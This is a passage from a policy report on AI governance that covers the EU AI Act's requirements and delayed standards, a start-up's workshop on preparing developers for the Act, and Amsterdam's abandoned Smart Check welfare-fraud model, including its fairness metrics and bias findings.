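Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limits. These requirements help the supermarket's recruiters, much as NIST's subcategory on explanation does, but they don't help the applicant.

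Article 86 lets her ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if a decision based on a listed high-risk system has a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define "main elements", so a supermarket could try to answer with just "your experience and qualifications". It may not be able to say much more if the provider has told it little about how the ranker works.

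The Act is weaker on stakeholder involvement. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who may be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, but they don't have to talk to anyone affected. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims but don't create duties, suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Article 27 also covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, so a supermarket that uses AI to rank CVs doesn't have to do the assessment.

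The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, lets deployers include parts of their existing data protection assessment in this one. The Commission's AI Office will also provide a questionnaire, including in automated form. These changes save duplicate work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without leaving the office.

Article 95 lists participation in design as one of the subjects for voluntary codes of conduct. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment, which would go much further.

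### Dates and missing standards

The Act applies in stages. The main dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, are these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
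| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans, and the marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The July amendment postponed the last two dates from August 2026 and August 2027. It postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. Without those rules in force, an applicant probably can't rely on that right before December 2027.

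The Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for the delay: many countries hadn't set up their supervisory authorities, and the technical standards weren't ready. These harmonised standards should turn the Act's general duties into instructions that engineers can follow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding duties.

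The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. In October 2025 they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

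By October 2026, one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in place and the rest were still in development. It has applied since 14 October, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, which is only one of the duties for high-risk AI, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

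The remaining standards will settle questions such as what a log has to contain, so it matters who writes them. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

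### A certificate for the company, duties for the product

A small company that wanted to prepare for the AI Act in 2025 had to work from the legal text. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how one start-up did this. The company has about ten people in development and related roles, and makes software that trains industrial workers and helps them do their tasks. None of its products was high-risk, but its leaders wanted to be ready in case the duties applied later.

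Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer and studied its preparations as a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. In this method, called insider action research, a member of an organisation helps to change it while studying the change. Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection with the company, supervised the research.

The start-up already held a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To get one, a company has to show an auditor that it has policies, responsibilities and procedures for governing its AI, such as a procedure for assessing risks and somebody in charge of it. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply to each system, including what this particular chatbot records, what its instructions contain and how a person can override it.

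Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare the certificate to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A furniture maker can hold an ISO 9001 certificate, but a customer can't learn from it how much weight a particular chair can bear. Similarly, the start-up had a management system but no good record of what its AI had done, so when customers reported errors, the developers had to rely on the customers' often incomplete descriptions.

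The certificate does give a company a head start. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* explains that firms with ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations. But EN 18286 is also a standard for how an organisation works and, like NIST's framework, leaves much for the development team to work out. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call this gap between company policy and daily development the "last mile", after the final and often most awkward stage of a delivery.

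### Fourteen requirements in ninety minutes

Jarvers began with the articles that mattered most to developers: the requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15), the transparency duties (Article 50), monitoring after release (Article 72) and the required contents of technical documentation (Annex IV). He drew on earlier work with legal scholars to condense them into 14 requirements in six groups, leaving out duties that mainly concerned company leaders or outside assessors. He and the chief technology officer adapted the requirements to the company's products in two meetings.

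The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders thought they could spare. Jarvers scheduled it during a two-day strategy meeting, when remote developers were already coming to headquarters. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner took part, two of them by video. An outside researcher helped run the session and took her own notes.

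1. **Presentation.** Jarvers introduced the Act and the 14 requirements.
2. **Assessment and ideas.** The participants split into three groups, each with two of the six sets of requirements. They wrote down what the product already did, what the team needed, and what it could do to meet each requirement.
3. **Ranking.** Everyone came back together and placed the proposals on a chart, with impact on one axis and effort on the other. They discussed each proposal until they agreed on its position.

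The schedule allowed 40 minutes for the second step, or less than nine minutes per requirement on average. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after Jarvers had simplified them.

| Group | Requirements | Where the proposals landed | Example of a first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 1 | Low impact, high effort | Draw diagrams of the system's architecture |
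| Data governance | 1 | Low impact, high effort | Draw a diagram of how data flow |
| Risk management | 1 | Low impact, high effort | Update the existing risk management system |
| Transparency | 4 | High impact, low effort, or close to it | Check where the product discloses its use of AI |
| Performance evaluation | 4 | High impact, high effort | Install a logging system |
| Human oversight and monitoring | 3 | High impact, low effort, or close to it | Document how people review the AI's output |

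The chart's label for low impact and high effort was "money pit".

After the workshop, the researchers refined the proposals and agreed on a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. They then entered the actions as tickets in Jira, which the team already used to manage its development work. This is a simple way to avoid putting legal duties in a separate document that developers never open.

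### Logging, disclosure and paperwork

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers saw the requirements, and followed one action from each for eight weeks.

Some requirements matched what the team already wanted. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system after release. The developers had been planning to install a tool for finding faults in their AI, and they chose Langfuse, open-source software that records a language model's inputs, outputs, response times and costs. Two developers spent about 32 hours on it between them. When they hit a configuration problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day, because a longer delay would have put a customer's delivery at risk. They finished in time, and an engineer reported that when customers had a problem,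 "now we can trace exactly what happened".

The one remaining gap the researchers note is that Langfuse identifies the customer's organisation but not the individual who checked the AI's output. Article 12 requires identifying that individual only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, so a company that supports industrial workers would hardly need to close the gap. Doing so would also mean keeping more data on individual workers.

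The product already met other requirements. Under Article 50, people must know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The company's chatbot had a name similar to that of a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon and an opening message that warned of mistakes. The team took about two hours to check and document this, and changed nothing in the product. The check was worthwhile because this duty applies to ordinary chatbots too, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The opening message also tells users that they remain responsible for their decisions, which goes beyond disclosure and may help the company more than the worker.

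The third pattern consisted of requirements that the developers considered disconnected from their work. For technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them at three levels of detail, which took about eight hours. The diagrams cover only part of what Annex IV requires. The developers called any other benefit of the diagrams "negligible" and worried about having to keep them up to date. They also saw little benefit in formal risk management. They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and they thought the documented process under Article 9 was for auditors.

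Data governance was in this group for a different reason. The company builds on other firms' models and doesn't train its own, so the team couldn't tell which data duties would apply to it. The Act limits these duties to the testing data when developers don't use techniques that involve training a model. It doesn't make clear how this limit applies to a company whose supplier did the training.

The start-up also faced uncertainty about its documentation. The Act provides for a simplified form for small companies, but the Commission still hadn't published one some twenty months after the Act came into force. The start-up could either write full documentation, which it might have to redo, or wait for the form. The July amendment confirms that the Commission must produce the form, extends it to somewhat larger companies, and requires any company that wants to simplify its documentation to use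 it. The workshop's plan for monitoring after release depended on another official template, which the Commission now has until September 2027 to publish.

Explanation played a small part in the plan. For Article 13, the team proposed better documentation for customers' technical staff, quality indicators, and marks showing where content came from. By this report's definitions, most of this is transparency rather than explanation. The team couldn't make another company's language model readable, but it could let a worker see which source an instruction was based on. That may well be more useful to someone working at a machine, who can check the source.

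### Whether developers care who benefits

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a duty when they can see that it benefits users or their own work, and are likely to treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors and regulators. They cite the chart, in which disclosure, oversight, logging and instructions for users ranked high on impact, while documentation and formal risk management ranked low.

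This is plausible, and it fits the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which a page of general duties made no measurable difference to developers' decisions. Some participants also changed their view of the Act. One wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", and another hadn't realised how many of the legal requirements were in the team's own interest.

But the chart doesn't show whether the beneficiary or something else explains the developers' views of the duties. The product already met several of the duties that benefit users, so the developers could praise them with almost no extra work. Logging did take work, but the developers had wanted to do it for their own reasons. None of the three actions that the researchers followed required laborious work purely for somebody else's benefit, which would be the hardest test of the theory. Data governance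 doesn't fit the theory well either. Better data would benefit users, but data governance ranked low because nobody knew what to do.

It is hard to be sure that the ranking came from the participants and not from the way the discussion was framed, although the researchers write that it did. Three days before the workshop, the participants received a survey with eight statements about governance, most of them about whether it helps or hinders product quality. At the end, they answered the same eight again and were asked for an example of a legal requirement that improved quality. So when they discussed "impact", they already had good reason to take it as impact on the product. If Jarvers had asked which requirements would matter most after an accident, documentation might have ranked higher.

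His double role adds to the problem. He selected the requirements, presented them and helped interpret the results, and he had a professional interest in making governance work at the company. The surveys asked for participants' names, and the second was filled in before they left the room, so it would have taken some courage to criticize their colleague's workshop. The researchers are open about all this. The outside facilitator and Papakyriakopoulos's weekly questions were sensible precautions, and the company could check the manuscript only for confidential information. An outsider would probably not have been able to watch the process.

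After a session devoted to finding common ground, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. That answer is more convincing because it was less welcome, and the two days spent on Langfuse support it. Six participants also wanted developers to help put new requirements into practice, four of them by sharing decisions with the governance officer, and none wanted merely to be informed. Eight people in one company can't show how common such attitudes are, and this company had certificates, a governance officer and willing leaders, which many start-ups lack.

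The product also wasn't high-risk, so no inspector was going to request the diagrams and the developers could dismiss them without consequences. A team facing a deadline and possible fines might take documentation more seriously, or it might produce a thick file just as grudgingly. We can't tell which from eight weeks of tracking three actions. The researchers also didn't measure whether the developers did worse work on requirements they disliked. Three developers helped make the diagrams accurate, which suggests they weren't just ticking boxes.

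A better test would give two similar teams the same documentation task and the legal text, but tell only one team who might need the document, such as a colleague who takes over the code next month or an investigator after an injury. Reviewers who didn't know which team was which could then try to answer questions about each system from its documents alone.

### Why outsiders need the paperwork

The developers' low opinion of documentation is understandable, because they know how their system works and the Act requires documentation for people who don't. Under the amended Article 11, it must demonstrate that a high-risk system meets the requirements and give authorities the information they need to check. Authorities will usually be the first outsiders to do so, because providers of most systems on the high-risk list, such as CV rankers and credit software, assess their own systems before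 release. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems may currently need an assessment by an independent body.

A company whose system has a use on the Act's high-risk list can still classify the system as not high-risk if it believes the system poses no significant risk. It must document its reasons before release, and authorities can ask to see them.

The start-up's check of its chatbot was a small example of the same thing. The company set the question, examined its own product and found that it had passed. The verdict seems right, but an outsider can confirm it only because somebody spent part of those two hours writing down the evidence. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight of self-interested organisations requires such evidence. They want developers to keep recording it and to understand why they have to.

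Presenting a legal duty as a product improvement is an effective way to get developers' attention, but it can crowd out other concerns, as Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer found among ethics staff. Some duties are worth fulfilling even if they don't improve the product.

The start-up should still address the developers' worry about upkeep, because an outdated diagram could mislead an inspector more than no diagram would. It could add a line to each release ticket asking whether the change affects the diagrams, and have a second developer confirm the answer. This would take a minute for most releases. The start-up could also use its Langfuse records as evidence in its risk assessment, as the workshop's plan proposed. Both steps would reduce the work that the developers objected to.

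The industrial workers who use the software have the strongest interest in the documents that the developers put in the money pit, but they weren't at the workshop. The researchers say clearly that a meeting of developers can't replace involving outsiders. If a customer wanted the software to evaluate its workers' performance, that use would be on the high-risk list. A wrong instruction at a machine could also injure someone. The July amendment excludes AI that only assists users from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An injured worker would want to know which part of the system had produced the instruction, what the company had known about its errors and who had decided that the risk was acceptable. The logs might answer the first question, but the worker would depend on the documents for the other two.

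## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: the advice followed and the system abandoned

Amsterdam asked representatives of benefit recipients for advice on Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city also picked an interpretable type of model, wrote impact assessments, tested for bias and described the system in a public register. It then tried the model on real applicants, was unhappy with the results and abandoned it.

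Outsiders could examine this system far more closely than most. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few AI systems in use in employment and welfare services have been independently evaluated. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests that followed.

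### Fewer investigations, more of them justified

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025). In the childcare benefits scandal, the national government, aided by a risk-profiling algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and the government resigned in 2021 (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

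Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. An investigation could delay money that people badly needed, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

Amsterdam meant Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

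The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not, by finding patterns in the applications that went with the label. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The data were also unrepresentative, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

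The finished model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model scored each application, and those above 0.56 went to the investigators.

### A model people could read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so the city didn't need post-hoc explanations. This type of model learns one curve for each feature. The curve for addresses, for example, shows how much the model adds or subtracts for one address, two addresses, three and so on. To score an application, the computer reads one value off each curve, adds the values to a fixed starting value and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

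total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here b is the starting value, each x is a fact about the applicant and each f is a curve. "Boosting" is how the software learns the curves. It starts with flat ones and cycles repeatedly through the features, one at a time, adjusting each curve slightly to correct some of the remaining errors. The method can also include pairwise terms for two features that matter in combination. For example, large assets might count for more if the applicant has received benefits before. People can read a pairwise term as a coloured grid.

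With invented values, one application might look like this:

| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefits | +0.35 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.30 |
| Assets | +0.10 |
| The other 12 features together | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **+0.30** |

A total of 0.30 gives a score of 0.57, just above the threshold. If one of the addresses is an error in the city's records, and two addresses add only 0.10, the score falls to 0.52 and the city does not investigate.

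A caseworker could use such a list to decide what to check first. But the curve only reflects a correlation in old cases, so it doesn't explain why somebody with three addresses should be less trustworthy. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, employees had training and written instructions to keep them from relying too much on the model.

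Auditors gained more from the openness. The journalists received several versions of the model and could see how it would score a hypothetical applicant. But the curves couldn't show whether the model treated foreigners worse, because nationality wasn't one of the features. Checking that required results for each group, and data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports therefore sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, although they saw no sign of manipulation. They also learned that the city could no longer reproduce its own split between training and test data, a gap in record-keeping that limits how useful even a readable model is to an auditor.

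Applicants gained the least. They could read in the register what kinds of data the model used and which employees would check its advice, but this is transparency rather than explainability. The entry describes no way for applicants to see their own scores or how much each factor contributed to them, though the model could have produced both.

### The Participation Council says no

The city presented its plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began. The Council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The team explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the Council wanted to know whether the system would help or harm her. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

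In March 2022 the Council asked the city to end the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on Amsterdam's research platform, credits the Council with valuable input and lists three objections. The Council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. It thought the use of so much personal data was disproportionate, since by its figures only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

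The development team removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, used fewer variables overall, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the city continued the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all given their approval.

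The Council's advice improved the model, but data scientists who can remove a variable usually lack the authority to cancel a project. That decision belonged to politicians, and the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the letter and in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

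### Four measures of fairness

The team first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as Westerners, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

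The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model and were more likely to send women and Dutch citizens for needless investigation. The model therefore hadn't simply copied the caseworkers' current errors, although the older labels it learned from may have contained different ones.

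Whether a model counts as biased depends partly on how bias is measured. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model. "Blameless" here means that an application didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
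| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | What share of blameless people does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants have a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of the flags on them are mistakes.

The figures also give each group's base rate, the share of applications that warranted investigation. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 209 of them rightly and 137 wrongly. Those 137 were 25.86% of the applicants who did not warrant investigation, so about 530 did not warrant it and 470 did, a base rate of about 47%. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 177, who were 43.88% of the roughly 403 who did not warrant investigation. That leaves 597 who did, a base rate of about 60%.

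When base rates differ between groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot be equal on all four measures. Suppose the city adjusted the model until it flagged the same share of both groups and the same share of its flags were wrong in each. It would then wrongly flag the same share of each whole group, for instance 137 people in every 1,000. But those 137 would come from 530 blameless Dutch people and only 403 blameless non-Dutch people, so the false positive rates would be 25.9% and 34.0%.

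Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing one kind of bias will invariably increase another. This is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. The mathematics only rules out closing all of them.

These figures don't show that 60% of foreigners in Amsterdam submit faulty applications, because Lighthouse Reports doesn't specify which of its three datasets they describe. The ratio between the two false positive shares is 1.29, which fits the 30% gap in the first test. But base rates of 47% and 60% fit the training and test data much better, since more than half of those cases were labelled investigation-worthy. The figures therefore probably describe people whom caseworkers had already singled out, judged by labels that the city itself considered subjective.

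Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that the base rates could differ because of inequality in society, faulty labels or both, and that telling these causes apart takes knowledge from outside the dataset. For example, applicants who don't speak Dutch well may make more mistakes on a form without being any more dishonest.

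### The city's choice

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The choice fits the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which recommends looking at wrong flags when a model's intervention can hurt people, and at missed cases when it helps them.

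The handbook calls this measure "group-size adjusted false positives" and notes that it is easier to calculate because a team needs only the number of people scored and the number wrongly flagged. The false positive rate also requires the number of blameless people among those the model did not flag, and usually nobody has checked them. Weerts warns that this makes error rates unreliable when only past inspections have labels.

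The handbook gets some measures wrong, however. It labels the formula for statistical parity "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of flags that are right. It then uses the formula for that share to calculate "equalized odds", a different measure, so a developer who copied it would test the wrong thing.

The city's measure can look fair even when blameless people in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in another, as with the 25.9% and 34.0% above. This matters less among ordinary applicants, because most of them are blameless. If 6% of one group and 8% of another warranted investigation, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of each whole group, the false positive rates would be 10.6% and 10.9%. The city's choice was therefore reasonable for the live system.

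It still did not fully reflect Dutch equal treatment rules, under which, according to Weerts, selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. A city that flagged far more foreigners than Dutch people would therefore have to justify the difference even if every flag were correct.

### Reweighting the old cases

To reduce the bias, the team gave some training cases more influence than others. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of whom are investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom are. A common version of the method makes both groups look as if 50 were:

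| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, blameless | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, blameless | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The software then refits its curves to the weighted cases. Nationality is still not an input, but the curves for features linked to it can change. If many blameless non-Western applicants have several addresses, those cases now count for more, and the curve for addresses becomes flatter.

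This largely worked in the city's tests. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal testing showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications for scrutiny. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap between people without children and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often. The city didn't notice the growing gap for parents because its bias analysis hadn't covered parenthood.

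Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that even if the model became fair to migrants as a whole, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A team can check a few such combinations of traits, but the groups soon become too small for reliable statistics.

Weerts's more basic objection is that corrections of this kind treat a gap the same way whatever caused it. If prejudiced caseworkers had mislabelled some blameless foreigners, the best remedy would be to correct those labels. Reweighting changed how much each group's cases counted, but it couldn't identify the mislabelled ones.

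### The live pilot of 2023

Sources give different start dates for the pilot. The city had planned to start in March 2023, but the register and Openresearch.amsterdam give April, and Lighthouse Reports gives June. The city may have started with a limited set of applicants and added all new applications later, which would explain some of the difference. By the end of the summer, the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications.

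This time a flag could have consequences. An employee first checked whether the flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated and gave advice, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. Caseworkers had previously treated these same groups worse. Investigations rose instead of falling, and Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of identifying an application worth investigating was almost the same as under the old process.

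The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 ordinary applications warrant investigation, and that a model makes errors at the rates in the Dutch column above. It would flag 31 of the 70 and 240 of the other 930. Almost nine in ten of those 271 flags would be wrong, and caseworkers would have flagged only about 70 people. The pilot used the reweighted model, so its real figures were different, but a threshold that suits data in which half the cases warrant investigation will usually be too low for ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that this is easy to fix.

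The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model met a different population. Employees decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement also affected the result. The gap could also be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean 98 wrongly flagged women, and a difference of 18 people could easily be accidental. The same percentage gap would be much less likely to arise by chance if there were three times as many wrong flags in both groups.

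Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and apparently better performance, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account is probably closer to the truth, because it worked from totals the city supplied, whereas Openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures. The two accounts differ less on bias. De Koning himself said the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

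In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He had set the condition that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination, and it couldn't. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council also ceased to exist in 2024.

The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. But as of its last change in September 2025, the entry still described the model as judging applications better than employees and treating almost all groups more equally. The city wrote this before the pilot and never corrected it, so a resident who consulted the register to find out what had happened would be misled.

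### Did the process work?

Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice in the responsible AI playbook and that the system still failed. But the process may still have worked, since the city decided in advance what it would measure, measured it, and stopped after about 1,600 applications. The childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, went on for six years. Openness also helped, because an alderman has a strong reason to take bad figures seriously when journalists can check them. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a heavily biased algorithm.

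The law also supports his decision. Weerts explains that an algorithm is discriminatory, and therefore illegal, if it indirectly disadvantages a protected group and isn't effective. If Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications, the city had little to justify even a modest gap between women and men.

People who worked on the model drew a different lesson. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans. The city had promised a report on bias among its employees but postponed it several times.

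This is a serious objection to what the city did next. The city had evidence that its caseworkers treated women and Dutch citizens unfairly, and they would also have failed the condition it set for the algorithm. But it could have dealt with their bias without an algorithm, for instance by having a second person review a sample of their referrals.

Another year might not have saved the model. Raising the threshold would have reduced investigations, but nobody knew why the bias had reversed, so any correction would have been a guess. A better trial would have scored applications without acting on the scores. Employees who didn't know the scores could then have examined the flagged applications and a random sample of the others, which would have produced reliable error rates. Such a trial would have been slow. If only 3% of applications are fraudulent, as the Participation Council believed,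 a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 fraudulent ones, too few to compare many groups. Weerts reports that Dutch organisations find random checks hard to justify, partly because inspectors see little point in examining people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city had asked the wrong question. In de Zwart's view, it had used everything in the responsible AI tool kit and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On this reading, the process let developers respond to a complaint about age but gave the city no way to act on the advice not to build the system. That advice was available in March 2022, before the first test results, the reweighting and the pilot, but the city stopped only later, because of its own measurements.

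The city started the pilot without first giving the city council the letter and asking it for a decision. The city could fairly answer that an advisory body shouldn't be able to veto policy, and that the Council's fears were only predictions until tested, but neither point explains this omission. Elected politicians might have approved the project, and they would then have been responsible for overruling the people it affected. Several data professionals Weerts interviewed said they didn't want to decide alone how much unequal treatment was acceptable, and felt that organisations sometimes left too much of this to developers.

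### What benefit recipients think of AI in welfare

De Koning attributed the Council's resistance partly to emotion and fear of another scandal. Research in other countries suggests its scepticism was fairly ordinary. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes three surveys by Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose between a human decision on a benefit after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection.

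Many people would accept slightly less accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Recipients understood the other group's views better. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

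Amsterdam faced a somewhat different choice. These systems granted or refused benefits, while Smart Check recommended investigations, and the city had promised fewer mistakes, not more. But many British participants said they would prefer human caseworkers even if AI were equally fast and accurate. The finding about wrong guesses is the most relevant to Amsterdam, because it suggests officials who don't depend on benefits can't safely rely on their own sense of what recipients would accept.

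Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to attend to the cost of living, the amount of paperwork and the distrust recipients felt from officials. IJmker discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. This algorithm would also need a bias test, because it could overlook some groups more than others, but someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
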